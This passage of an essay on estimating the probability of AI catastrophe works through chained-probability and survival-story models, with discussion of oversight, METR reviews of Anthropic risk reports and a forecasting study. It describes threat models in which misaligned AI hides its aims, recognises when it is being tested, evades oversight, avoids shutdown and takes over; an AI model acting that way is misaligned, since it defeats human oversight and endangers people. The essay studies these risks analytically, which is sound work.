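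Harms suggests using only two stages: people might not build superintelligence, and if they do, it might turn out fine. Bentham's Bulldog's numbers give a 2.9% chance of catastrophe if people build it. Harms thinks anyone who puts this chance below 5% is overconfident or uninformed.

The criticism applies most strongly to the two alignment steps. Together they imply a 91% chance that either ordinary training or something better will solve alignment. Someone who would have said 80% if asked about both at once should replace the 9% chance of failure with 20%, which raises the total to 5.8%. Alternatively, we can keep the steps separate and adjust the later estimates more for the earlier failures. If ordinary training has failed, alignment is probably hard, so the chance that better methods fail too might be 60% instead of 30%. If both have failed, the AI may be good at hiding its aims, so the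 chance that people don't shut it down might be 60% instead of 40%. The total is then 7.8%, three times the original. The last step needs less adjustment because, as Bentham's Bulldog rightly says, whether an AI can defeat humanity depends mostly on things other than why alignment failed.

Harms uses the method he has been criticising when he turns to the near misses. He says that for a shutdown to save us, the AI has to be frightening, and people have to notice, unite against it, win, and then ban the technology more or less permanently. With an 80% chance for each step, the probability of all five is 33%, not 60%. Using 33% in the original chain raises the risk from 2.6% to 4.4%. But these steps are linked as well. A government that has united with others and defeated a dangerous AI would surely be more willing than most to ban it, so 80% may be too low for the last step.

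None of these corrections brings the total close to the certainty of Yudkowsky and Soares. Bentham's Bulldog thinks there is a 70% chance that ordinary training will be enough, while Yudkowsky and Soares think there is almost no chance. Harms calls this the disagreement least likely to be settled, and it would remain even if everyone stopped multiplying probabilities.

### Checks for any chain

A reader can test a chained estimate for these errors without being an expert on AI:

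- Start with the last stage. Imagine reading in the news that all the earlier ones have happened, and ask whether you would still bet at the stated odds. Silver's forecast would have failed this test.
- Write the reasons for each number next to it. Cross out any reason that can't be true if the earlier stages have happened, and estimate the stage again.
- Merge two neighbouring stages and estimate them as one, preferably before looking at their product. If the answers differ, find out which of them overlooked something.
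- Ask of each stage whether the catastrophe could still happen without it. If it could, the chain needs another branch, or the total applies to only one kind of catastrophe.
- If the list contains setbacks, look for strokes of luck that would have the opposite effect.
- Work out what the stages would have to average to give a different total. With six stages, a total of 1% needs an average of 46%, a total of 10% needs 68%, and a total of 50% needs 89%. Someone who finds 68% as easy to defend as 46% has little reason to prefer 1% to 10%.
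- Decide what you will do at different levels of risk before you calculate the total, as Kaufman did with cryonics. It is then harder to keep adding stages until the answer suits you.

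## Starting from survival: does safety need one success or all of them?

Suppose there are four safeguards against an AI catastrophe, each with a 50% chance of working, independently of the others. If one working safeguard is enough to save humanity, a catastrophe happens only if all four fail, which has a probability of 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. If humanity needs all four to work, its chance of survival is 6.25% and the risk of catastrophe is 93.75%. The risk is 31.25% if at least two must work, and 68.75% if at least three must work.

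Carlsmith's total stayed the same when he asked about survival instead of doom, because he reworded the same six premises. Here the total changes, even with the same probabilities, because the analyst has changed what people need to survive.

*Conjunctive vs. disjunctive risk models*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls a model of risk *conjunctive* if a disaster needs several conditions together, and *disjunctive* if any one of several conditions is enough. It cites Carlsmith's chain as a conjunctive model and an argument by Soares as a disjunctive one. A conjunctive disaster can't be more likely than its least likely condition, and a disjunctive one can't be less likely than its most likely condition. According to the entry, both kinds of model are simplifications, since real disasters can mix the two.

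### Four survival stories

The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, in *AI Survival Stories* (2025), start from a two-step argument that AI will become extremely powerful and that, if it does, it will destroy humanity. They then describe four ways in which one of these steps could fail:

- **Technical plateau:** scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful.
- **Cultural plateau:** humanity bans the research that would make it so.
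- **Alignment:** extremely powerful AI exists, but its goals keep it from destroying humanity.
- **Oversight:** extremely powerful AI exists and some of it wants to destroy humanity, but people can reliably detect and disable it.

Vredenburgh says this reverses the usual reasoning, because we assume that powerful AI will destroy us and then look for ways we might survive. Cappelen and colleagues want to shift the burden of proof. A sceptic who only has to criticise a story of doom can point out that it is speculative, but stories of survival may be just as speculative.

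They ask about the next few thousand years, whereas Carlsmith's deadline was 2070. They use "destroy" to mean extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, or a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices. They don't count a future in which AIs hold political power but leave people much personal freedom, although it would probably count as disempowerment in Carlsmith's chain.

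Each survival story has its own difficulties. A technical plateau would have to prevent more than superintelligence, since millions of human-level AIs in charge of factories and weapons might be dangerous enough to destroy humanity. A ban would require countries to agree that AI is an existential threat and then give up its benefits while rivals were tempted to cheat.

AIs can be aligned without being morally perfect, as long as they have no reason to destroy us. But Cappelen and colleagues doubt that harmless indifference would last, because a company whose AI left for outer space would try to build another that stayed and did something useful.

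To calculate the risk, Cappelen and colleagues imagine humanity tossing up to four coins, each with its own bias. If the first lands heads, humanity survives and the game is over. If it lands tails, humanity tosses the second, and so on. Four tails mean destruction. The bias of each coin stands for the chance that a survival story succeeds, given that the earlier ones have failed. They work through five sets of numbers:

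| | Technical plateau | Cultural plateau | Alignment | Oversight | Risk of destruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 10% | 20% | 50% | 40% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 5% | 30% | 20% | 10% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 10% | 10% | 10% | 10% | 65.6% |

For the alignment fan, for example, the four chances of failure are 90%, 80%, 50% and 60%, which multiply to 21.6%.

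This is the same algebra as a chain of stages leading to doom. Dangerous AI arrives if both plateaus fail, it is misaligned if alignment fails, and people can't stop it if oversight fails. The four-stage example at the start, with stage probabilities of 90%, 40%, 30% and 80%, gives the same 8.64% risk as four safeguards that succeed with probabilities of 10%, 60%, 70% and 20%. So the survival stories don't avoid the multiple-stage fallacy, because someone who thinks of ten ways to survive and gives each a middling chance of success will get a tiny risk of doom.

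Two numbers in the preprint are wrong, and the published version repeats both. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a hesitant pessimist who gives each story a 5% to 25% chance of success, and they put the resulting risk between roughly 24% and 81%. The lower end should be 0.75⁴, or about 32%; 24% is roughly 0.75⁵. They also write that the strong optimist thinks survival is 6,561 times as likely as the pessimist does. That is the ratio of their risks of destruction, which are 65.61% for the pessimist and 0.01% for the optimist. Their chances of survival, 34.39% and 99.99%, differ by a factor of only 2.9.

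### How much optimism it takes

Cappelen and colleagues conclude that the risk is significant, "say at least 5%". Suppose there is an 80% chance that one of the plateaus saves us. Extremely powerful AI then emerges in the other 20% of cases, and alignment or oversight has to succeed in more than 75% of those to keep the total risk below 5%. They consider this a strong commitment for an optimist.

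It is weaker than it sounds. Two safeguards that each work half the time give a 75% chance that at least one works, so the moderate optimist's numbers for alignment and oversight are already enough. The 80% chance of a plateau seems much harder to defend, since the plateau would have to last for thousands of years. Someone who gives a plateau a 20% chance needs a 93.75% chance that alignment or oversight works, which requires each to work 75% of the time.

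Whether such confidence is unreasonable depends on the arguments about AI, not on the multiplication. In *Defending Alignment*, Svarc (2025) argues that Cappelen and colleagues have not shown that extremely powerful AI would come into destructive conflict with people. Countries, for example, often have conflicting goals without destroying one another.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne reply to their critics that countries deter each other because they can do each other comparable damage, and that people might have no way to deter a superintelligent AI. They also say that, for their purposes, the argument that AIs will tend to seek power only has to lower the chance of alignment by a few percentage points, and that they never set out to prove alignment will fail.

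Lowering a probability by a few percentage points won't persuade an optimist, though. Someone who gives the plateaus an 80% chance, alignment 90% and oversight 50% puts the total risk at 1%. Lowering alignment to 85% raises the risk to 1.5%. To raise it to 5% by changing only one of these two estimates, Cappelen and colleagues would have to show that alignment is no better than an even bet, or that a lasting plateau has no chance of happening.

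Dependence between the stories is a better reason to raise the estimate. Cappelen and colleagues call the challenges to the four stories structurally independent, but they accept that the challenges to alignment and oversight overlap. An AI in conflict with people is harder to align and to control. If a failure of alignment lowers the moderate optimist's chance of successful oversight from 50% to 25%, the total risk rises from 6.25% to 9.4%.

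### When everything has to go right

Soares thinks that survival needs many successes. He argued in July 2022 that most possible futures end in ruin and that humanity has to follow a narrow course to avoid it. He put the chance of ruin in our lifetimes above 90%, without counting deliberate misuse. His requirements fall into three groups:

- **The state of the world.** Someone needs a plan for using AI that stops anyone else's AI from destroying the world. A leading developer has to know the plan, accept it and have enough time to carry it out, and governments must not get in the way.
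- **The technical work.** Researchers have to notice every lethal problem early enough to solve it, and they have to do much of the work before they have an AGI to study.
- **The developer.** Its managers have to tell real solutions from fake ones while under pressure to move fast. Its staff have to recognise warning signs and keep the technology from leaking.

Soares grants that these requirements are linked, so the chance of survival is higher than the product of their separate probabilities. He thinks the main link is how competent humanity is. Suppose survival requires ten successes, and there is a 10% chance that humanity is competent. If it is, each success has a 95% chance, and if not, each has a 30% chance. The overall probability of each success is then 36.5%, and multiplying ten of those gives 0.004%. The chance of survival is actually about 6%, nearly all of it from the case where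 humanity is competent.

Multiplying the requirements for survival without conditioning each on the earlier ones is the same mistake as multiplying the stages of doom that way, but it makes the estimate far too pessimistic. Soares avoids this by keeping his estimate of survival at least as high as the chance that he is wrong about humanity's competence, however many problems he lists. He doesn't think that chance is high, partly because of how badly the American government handled Covid-19.

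*Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* includes a shorter argument from Soares, which lists three requirements for surviving until 2070. Carlsmith replied there that the argument depends on whether humanity really needs all three, and he thought the probability that it does was clearly below 100%. For instance, even if AI arrives soon, people might survive because alignment turns out to be easy enough for a mediocre research community to solve.

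This doubt makes a large difference. If you are 80% sure that humanity needs all four of the safeguards at the start of this section, and think that otherwise any one will do, the chance of survival is 0.8 × 6.25% + 0.2 × 93.75%, or 23.75%. That is almost four times the 6.25% you would get if you were certain that all four were needed. Soares himself says that some of his requirements can stand in for others. A good enough technical solution might make up for a badly run company.

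### Avoiding a catastrophe or reaching safety

Lifland had a related complaint about Carlsmith's report. He thought its six premises lead readers to ask how likely a particular AI, or group of AIs, is to take over, and that they should also ask how likely humanity is to reach a state in which nobody will deploy such an AI. He compared this to a board game, where players aim for positions from which they can expect to win. For humanity, one such position might be an agreement among the major developers to slow down, with safe and limited AIs helping to catch anyone who breaks it.

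If twenty developers each have an independent 5% chance of deploying an AI that takes over, the chance that at least one does so is 64%. A reader who pictures only one fairly careful company might put the probability of disempowerment near 5%, overlooking the other nineteen developers.

The same applies over time. A constant risk of 1% a year leaves humanity a 0.7% chance of lasting 500 years. If the yearly risk starts at 1% but falls by a tenth every year, the total risk over all future time is about 9.5%. Over a long horizon, reaching a state in which the risk keeps falling therefore matters more than avoiding a catastrophe this decade.

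Carlsmith replied that asking whether humanity reaches an ideal future would bring in misuse, mediocre outcomes and risks unrelated to AI, which were outside his report. But he agreed that it matters whether people reach a state in which nobody deploys AI that disempowers humanity. Lifland's point affects an estimate with a 2070 deadline less than an estimate of P(doom) with no deadline, because a success that lasts only until 2071 still counts as survival by 2070. Even so, every developer has to avoid deploying such AI until the deadline.

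### One safeguard, many requirements

Cappelen and colleagues disagree with Soares less than the two formulas suggest. In their model, one safeguard is enough for survival, but that safeguard may need many things to go right. Oversight, for example, has to work for every dangerous AI, in every country, for thousands of years. To have even a 50% chance of lasting 3,000 years, it would have to keep the yearly risk of destruction to about 1 in 4,300.

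They give three reasons to doubt that oversight can be this reliable:

- Most safety methods depend at some point on something fallible, such as a human supervisor or a shutdown switch.
- AI might help people make AI safer, but new abilities will sometimes outrun the methods for controlling them, and a few such periods could be enough to destroy us.
- If people do manage to control a powerful AI, its developers will be tempted to build a more powerful one.

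Small risks add up like this only if they are at least partly independent. If a 1% yearly risk reflects doubt about whether a safety method works at all, a century without accidents should remove most of that doubt. Harms's imaginary forecaster ignored this when multiplying a hundred yearly chances of survival.

A ban also has to hold everywhere and indefinitely. A more realistic model might therefore require only one of the four safeguards to work, but split each safeguard into several requirements that must all be met. If each safeguard has three requirements, each with an independent 50% chance, it works 12.5% of the time and the risk of doom is 0.875⁴, or 59%. That is well above 6.25% and well below 93.75%, although every input is still 50%.

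### The fallacy in reverse

A long list of requirements for survival can make doom look too likely, just as a long list of stages leading to doom can make it look too unlikely. If humanity could fail in twenty independent ways, each with a 0.5% chance, the total risk would be 9.5%. An analyst who is reluctant to give such small numbers and enters 5% for each gets 64%. Students in Tversky and Koehler's study made a similar mistake when estimating the likelihood of unnatural causes of death.

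People rarely write this calculation down. More often, they call the case for doom "disjunctive" and list the dangers without giving a total probability. With a chain like Carlsmith's, a critic can at least say which probability seems wrong.

A list of dangers supports this kind of argument only if each item would be fatal *by itself*. If a developer leaks some of its research, for example, it may lose part of its lead over its rivals, but humanity might still survive. The list also has to cover whether a misaligned AI, once built, could defeat humanity, which Soares nearly takes for granted in his requirements. Someone who gives a misaligned AI a 60% chance of winning can't get a risk of takeover above 60%, however many ways of building one are on the list.

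Soares's list may still be right. A critic has to show that some requirement is unnecessary or more likely to be met than Soares thinks, not just that the list is long. To avoid the multiple-stage fallacy, Soares suggests writing out what a catastrophe requires and what survival requires, then reconciling the two. Carlsmith found this helpful but thought that some events need more coincidences than others. Being struck by lightning while winning the lottery, for example, is unlikely however the alternative is described.

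### An upper bound and a lower bound

The philosopher Leonard Dung, in *Estimating the Probability of AI Existential Catastrophe* (2025), also recommends using both survival stories and chains of stages leading to catastrophe to estimate the risk. If AI destroys humanity, every survival story must have failed. But all the stories on a list can fail without AI destroying humanity, because people may survive in a way that nobody listed. The probability that they all fail is therefore an upper bound on P(doom). The probability of a chain of stages is a lower bound, since a catastrophe can happen without following the chain.

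The product is an upper bound on P(doom) if doom requires every factor, and a lower bound if the factors together guarantee doom. If both are true, the product is exactly P(doom). This holds whether the factors sound like successes or failures.

Dung's example of a missing story is a world with many superhuman AIs, some or all of them misaligned. No single AI can take over because the others would stop it, much as no single person has managed to destroy humanity so far. This differs from ordinary oversight because people don't detect or disable the dangerous AIs.

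One could add a fifth story called "any other way of surviving", which would make the list complete by definition. Dung thinks this wouldn't help, because to estimate a story's probability we need to have thought about what happens in it, and this one contains only what we haven't thought of. Broadening the oversight story to include worlds with many AIs doesn't help either if the analyst never considered such worlds when estimating its probability.

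Cappelen and colleagues accept that their method gives an upper bound in principle, but they doubt that the bound is much too high. They compare the method to estimating whether a friend will come to a party. You list the obvious reasons for staying away, such as illness, a better party or a babysitter who cancels, and give each a probability. Your friend could stay away for some other reason, but that would be surprising.

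The comparison with a party is too generous, because people have been to many parties and know why guests don't turn up, while nobody has seen a civilisation live through the arrival of superhuman AI. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein found that even with something as familiar as a car that won't start, people badly underestimate how much a list of possible causes leaves out.

If a missing story has a chance *q* of saving humanity after all the others have failed, including it multiplies the risk by 1 − *q*. To halve the estimate, it would need a 50% chance of success after both plateaus, alignment and oversight had failed, which seems optimistic. But a 20% chance would lower the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 5%, the figure that Cappelen and colleagues use as their example of a significant risk.

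They are willing to add Dung's world of many AIs as a fifth story, though they aren't sure how safe it would be. If the AIs bargain, the aligned ones may secure a share of the world's resources for people. But the AIs might fight instead, and it may be easier for misaligned AIs to destroy humanity than for aligned ones to protect it. Aligned AIs might also be weaker, if making an AI safe reduces its abilities.

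### Unknown stories and failed bans

Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, a separate commentary on the same paper, questions whether we can put a number on the missing stories. Adding an "anything else" story with a 50% chance of success lowers the moderate optimist's risk from 6.25% to 3.125%. But if "anything else" turns out to be four separate stories, each with a 50% chance, the risk falls to 0.39%. Grossi concludes that there is no sensible number, or even range, for the unknown stories, and so probably none for P(doom) either.

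This goes too far, because the 0.39% depends on each unknown story keeping a 50% chance after every other story has failed. A world that has failed to ban, align or control dangerous AI will probably be bad at other things too, so later stories deserve lower probabilities. We can also try several values for the combined chance of the unknown stories and see whether the conclusion changes. At 10%, 30% and 50%, the moderate optimist's risk is 5.6%, 4.4% and 3.1%, respectively. Someone who would act on any risk above 1% would act in all three cases.

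Grossi also argues that total ignorance about the four listed stories should give a risk higher than 6.25%. Some methods of oversight use AI to watch other AI, which works only if the watching AI is aligned. Suppose these methods account for half of the 50% chance that oversight succeeds. If alignment fails, oversight has only a 25% chance of success, and the total risk becomes 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.75, or 9.4%. This is a 50% increase, although Grossi describes it as roughly 33%. Banning powerful AI is also a crude form of oversight, and it is unavailable once a ban has failed. If AI-based oversight, bans and the remaining methods each account for a third of the 50%, only the last third remains and the risk is 10.4%.

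But the moderate optimist's 50% for oversight is already conditional on the failure of the plateaus and alignment, so nothing needs to be subtracted from it. The result also depends on how we divide up the methods. With four equally likely kinds of oversight, only one of which needs aligned AI, the risk would be 7.8%. Grossi's example is more useful as a warning to people who do have reasons for their numbers. If they are optimistic about oversight because they expect AI to help with it, their estimate needs to reflect how much of that help would remain if alignment had failed.

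Grossi also objects that trying to use one safeguard can damage the next. For example, an accident might frighten governments into trying to ban advanced AI. Research would lose its funding, but the ban might eventually fail, and AI might become extremely powerful mostly by improving itself. By then, people's methods of oversight would be out of date. Grossi thinks something similar may have happened with nuclear power, where accidents slowed the research that could have produced safer reactors. An AI might also learn that people had tried to prevent its existence, and treat them as a threat.

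The chain rule can handle this if we estimate the risk separately with and without an attempted ban. Suppose there is no technical plateau. If no ban is attempted, alignment and oversight each have a 50% chance of success, so the risk is 25%. A failed ban lowers those chances to 40% for alignment and 30% for oversight, which raises the risk to 42%. If a ban has a 50% chance of success, attempting it lowers the risk to 21%. If it has only a 20% chance, attempting it raises the risk to 33.6%. On these numbers, a ban is worth attempting only if its chance of success is above about 40%.

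Safety work can also make a ban less likely. Cappelen and colleagues imagine a safety system that stops an AI from destroying a small city in 2030. Nobody is frightened enough to halt AI development, and in 2040 a more powerful AI defeats the system and destroys humanity. They want campaigners to be ready to use an accident, or a near miss, to win support for a ban, but they don't conclude that people should let accidents happen.

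### Whether rough estimates give bounds

Dung's bounds follow logically, but they hold only if the probabilities are right. Suppose that with unlimited time to think, an analyst would put P(doom) at 10%. The analyst's survival stories leave out one way to survive, so multiplying the correct chances of failure would give 12.5%, a valid upper bound. If the analyst sets each of the four chances of failure a fifth too low, the product is 5.1%, which is about half of the right answer and therefore not an upper bound.

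The chain can also overestimate the risk. Suppose it covers most routes to catastrophe and would give 8% with the right numbers. If the analyst overstates each of its six probabilities by a tenth of its value, the supposed lower bound comes out at 14.2%.

Dung suggests a useful check. If the lower bound is above the upper one, at least one estimate must be wrong. This would expose the errors above, since 14.2% is higher than 5.1%. But an analyst who is too optimistic about the survival stories will probably be too optimistic about the chain as well. If each of the six stages is a tenth too *low*, the chain gives 4.3%. The two methods then put the risk between 4.3% and 5.1%, a narrow range that looks like agreement but excludes the right answer.

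The check also works only if one person makes both estimates, for the same outcome and deadline. Carlsmith's 5.1% is his estimate of the risk of disempowerment by 2070, while the 6.25% belongs to a moderate optimist whom Cappelen and colleagues invented to illustrate the risk of destruction over thousands of years. The two figures therefore don't narrow down the risk, even though they are only about a percentage point apart. The strong optimist's 0.01% is far below Carlsmith's lower bound, but this only means that the two disagree.

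To get somewhat trustworthy bounds, an analyst should use the lowest plausible probability for each survival story and for each stage in the chain. If each survival story could have a success rate as low as 30%, the upper bound is 0.7⁴, or 24%. If the stages in the four-stage example could be as low as 80%, 20%, 15% and 60%, the lower bound is 1.4%. This range is wide, but it no longer depends on every estimate being exactly right.

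Suppose one person's survival stories give an upper bound of 20% on P(doom), and their chain gives a lower bound of 8%. The 12% in between covers futures in which every listed safeguard fails but the listed path to catastrophe isn't completed. Some of these futures end in a different kind of catastrophe, and in others people survive in a way that isn't listed. Someone who thinks two-thirds of them turn out well should put P(doom) at 12%. Someone who can't describe any of them now knows which futures to think about next.

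## Revising the chain as evidence arrives

Carlsmith published his estimate in 2021, and some of the events he forecast may already have happened. The simplest way to revise a chained estimate is to set a stage's probability to 100% once it has happened, then multiply the probabilities of the remaining stages. Once everyone agrees that people can build APS systems at an affordable price, Carlsmith's 65% for timelines becomes 100% and his total rises from 5.1% to 7.9%. If people also have strong incentives to build them, it rises to 9.9%.

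Setting a completed stage's probability to 1 and leaving the later estimates unchanged works only if the way the stage happened has no bearing on the later ones. Carlsmith's 7.9%, the risk given that APS systems become feasible by 2070, is an average over every way that could happen, early or late, with careful developers or reckless ones. Once it happens, we will know something about which of these cases we are in.

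### Fast arrivals and quiet years

In the four-stage example, AGI arrives by 2050 with probability 90%, and the later stages have probabilities of 40%, 30% and 80%. Suppose the 90% is made up of a 30% chance that AGI arrives before 2030 and a 60% chance that it arrives later. The analyst puts the probability of misalignment at 60% if AGI arrives before 2030, because there is less time for safety research, and at 30% if it arrives later. The weighted average is still 40%.

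| What the analyst has learned | Misalignment | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 40% | 8.6% |
| AGI has arrived, date unknown | 40% | 9.6% |
| AGI has arrived fast | 60% | 14.4% |
| AGI has arrived slowly | 30% | 7.2% |

Setting the probability of AGI's arrival to 100% and changing nothing else gives 9.6%, which is too low after a fast arrival and too high after a slow one. In the last row, the risk falls even though a stage on the path to catastrophe has happened. This is because a slow arrival rules out both the safe worlds without AGI and the worlds where it arrives fast, which were the most dangerous.

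Christiano thinks speed would make several later stages more likely. In an interview quoted in *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he says that AI companies' security is too weak for them to build a very powerful system and safely keep it to themselves, because somebody would probably steal or leak it. He also doubts that their risk assessments would detect the danger in time. He puts the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if developers don't slow down, and the risk of losing control in that year at significantly more than 10% if they go at full speed. If only superintelligence could cause that loss, the risk given its arrival is over 30%. Carlsmith's numbers give 7.9% for a much longer period.

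Good behaviour should lower the estimate for misalignment, but the total may hardly move. Suppose AGI has arrived, so the risk is 9.6%. Half of all misaligned AIs are clumsy and would do something alarming within a year. The other half hide their aims. The hidden ones have a 45% chance of gaining a decisive advantage and the clumsy ones 15%, which average to the 30% in the chain. An aligned AI has a 5% chance of alarming people by accident. Then a year goes by and nothing alarming happens:

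P(misaligned | quiet year) = (0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.95) = 26%

An analyst who updates only the probability of misalignment gets 0.26 × 0.3 × 0.8, or 6.2%. But any misaligned AI remaining after a quiet year must be one of the hidden ones, so the second factor must rise from 30% to 45%, which brings the total to 9.4%. The quiet year therefore lowers the probability of misalignment by a third but barely changes the risk. If only one misaligned AI in ten could stay quiet for a year, the same evidence would lower the risk to 2.4%.

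Evaluators use this kind of evidence. In March 2026, METR (2026), which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's report on the sabotage risk from its model Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the model's misaligned actions was very low, but said its confidence was based partly on the model's weeks of public use without a major incident. It also worried that the model might recognise when it was being tested. A misaligned model that could do this would be more likely to produce good test results, so those results would be less informative.

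A weak AI's good behaviour is also little evidence of how a strong one will behave. A misaligned system that is waiting for a good chance to take power will look the same as an aligned one until that chance comes. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic thought most current language models were "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones (*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, posted as evhub, 2025).

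Bad behaviour by AI systems can change two factors in opposite directions. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing down some of their training to improve safety after what *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) calls a wave of misalignment incidents. The incidents are a reason to raise the estimate for misalignment, but the slowdown, if it lasts, is a reason to lower the estimates for later factors in the chain. Carlsmith hoped warning shots would work this way.

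### Arrival, as seen in late 2026

The first premise may already be true by Carlsmith's fairly low bar. In 2026, AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open questions in mathematics, in 88 hours. Language models can also explain what they could do with more computing power. An analyst could now defend a probability of 95% or more for this premise.

People still disagree about when AI will be able to do everything. Earlier in 2026, Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on a podcast, would have said that superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), he now expects AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

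Patel starts with mathematics, where AI went from losing marks in school competitions to settling problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. It did this mainly through persistence and by connecting ideas from different fields, without inventing deep new theories. Patel thinks the lack of such theories matters less in AI research, because a company only needs to find which changes improve its models and can measure the result. He adds that Anthropic said publicly in September that Claude "leads" more than 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February.

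One critic objected that choosing what to measure is most of the work, since a model can keep improving on a badly chosen measure without becoming more useful. *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026) replies that some measures are hard to fake, such as how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. Patel also acknowledges that current AIs are worse than people at almost everything.

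Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. In Patel (2026), *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, Erdil gives about a 20% chance that AI better than any human expert emerges from an intelligence explosion before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. They disagree mostly about whether AI could keep improving itself very quickly with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data. Erdil doesn't think the evidence supports much confidence that the process would go far before stalling.

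How much this affects the total depends on the deadline. Suppose two people agree that the stages after arrival multiply to 9.6%, but one uses Erdil's chance of arrival before 2029 and the other uses Kokotajlo's, taken as 50%. Their totals are 1.9% and 4.8%. If the deadline is 2050 instead, and the first person gives arrival a 70% chance and the second 95%, the totals become 6.7% and 9.1%. The ratio between the totals falls from 2.5 to less than 1.4, and it would keep falling with later deadlines.

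If someone already put arrival by 2050 at 90%, news from mathematics, however impressive, can't raise their total by more than a ninth unless it also changes the probability of a later stage. Patel's essay probably should change a later probability. If automated research squeezes several years of progress into one, people have less time to notice that alignment has failed and respond. That affects the probabilities of misalignment and decisive advantage much more than a shift in the arrival date does.

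For some people, though, the total has been low mainly because they thought AGI was unlikely to arrive soon. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, and 42% agreed that AGI was too far away to be worth worrying about. Someone who raises their probability of AGI by 2050 from 10% to 90% should multiply their total by nine, but it isn't clear how many of these experts would. Field found that the experts' beliefs clustered, and those who saw AI as a controllable tool also tended to think that people could turn off a misbehaving system. An expert who stops believing that AGI is far away may still be unworried because they think it could be turned off.

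### Low risk because the models are weak

In its August 2026 assessment of the risks from its own models, Anthropic raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", as a blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), notes.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) assesses misalignment through a series of claims, much like a chain of probabilities stated in words instead of numbers. Anthropic considers models unlikely to have strong hidden abilities, and it considers severe, undetected misalignment that affects everything a model does "very unlikely". If such misalignment does exist, Anthropic thinks its safeguards are only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe. Most of the reassurance about this kind of misalignment therefore has to come from the earlier claims.

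In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low as of July 2026. They similarly attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities, and gave much less credit to safeguards or alignment training. They did not think the evidence came close to ruling out misalignment, and they weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. The review was fairly light and relied only on the risk report. Anthropic had the right to block the review or cut parts of it, but did neither.

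A low total means something different depending on which factor keeps it low. Imagine two companies that both report a 0.5% risk for the coming year:

- **The first company's model is weak.** There is a 2% chance that it is capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and a 25% chance of catastrophe if it is.
- **The second company's model is well controlled.** There is a 50% chance that it is capable enough, and a 1% chance of catastrophe if it is.

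Two years later, both companies' models are certainly capable enough, and nothing else has changed, so the first company's risk is now 25% and the second's is 1%. A small factor has the most room to rise, and capability is the one factor that every AI company is spending billions to raise. To stay at 0.5%, the first company would have to cut its other factor from 25% to 0.5% in the same two years. That would require very fast progress on alignment or safeguards, which METR's reviewers gave the least credit.

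The words "as of July 2026" matter because the first company's estimate covers only its current models and needs replacing whenever they improve. Forecasts should also include the expected rise in capability. If an analyst thinks the first company's capability factor will be 2% this year, 10% next year and 50% the year after, and the other factors stay the same, the yearly risks are 0.5%, 2.5% and 12.5%. The combined risk over three years is about 15%, compared with about 1.5% if the yearly risk stayed at 0.5%.

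The factor is also getting harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 in June on 38 of its hardest software tasks, it had too few sufficiently hard tasks to establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. It still judged from all the evidence that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks. By November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities that matter for AI research were improving faster and had become harder to measure.

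Better access that autumn led the evaluators to a less reassuring conclusion. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), they again agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Outsiders can check only part of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), saying that it could help other developers move faster.

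### Eight weeks of argument

If new evidence moved everyone towards the same number, their starting estimates wouldn't matter much. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute tested how far this happens by bringing together 22 people who strongly disagreed about AI. Eleven were sceptics, of whom nine were superforecasters and two were experts. The other eleven were concerned about AI, and all were experts recommended by Open Philanthropy staff and others in effective altruism. Over eight weeks, the participants read, wrote forecasts and argued online and on video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

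The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% at the start of the project to 0.12% at the end, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. Many participants said the project's arguments weren't why they had changed their estimates. Each side could summarise the other's case accurately, so a lack of understanding doesn't explain the remaining disagreement very well.

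Nearly all of the two groups' disagreement about risk concerns what happens after powerful AI arrives. The sceptics gave a median probability of 90% to powerful AI by 2100, meaning AI that exceeds human cognitive performance in over 95% of economically relevant fields, and the concerned group gave 88%. Dividing each group's risk by its probability of arrival gives roughly 0.13% for the sceptics and 23% for the concerned group. The concerned group's median date for AI replacing people as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450.

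The participants also looked for *cruxes*, questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI had developed dangerous abilities, such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. The institute expected one of the top cruxes to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents by about 5%, or 1.2 of 22.7 percentage points.

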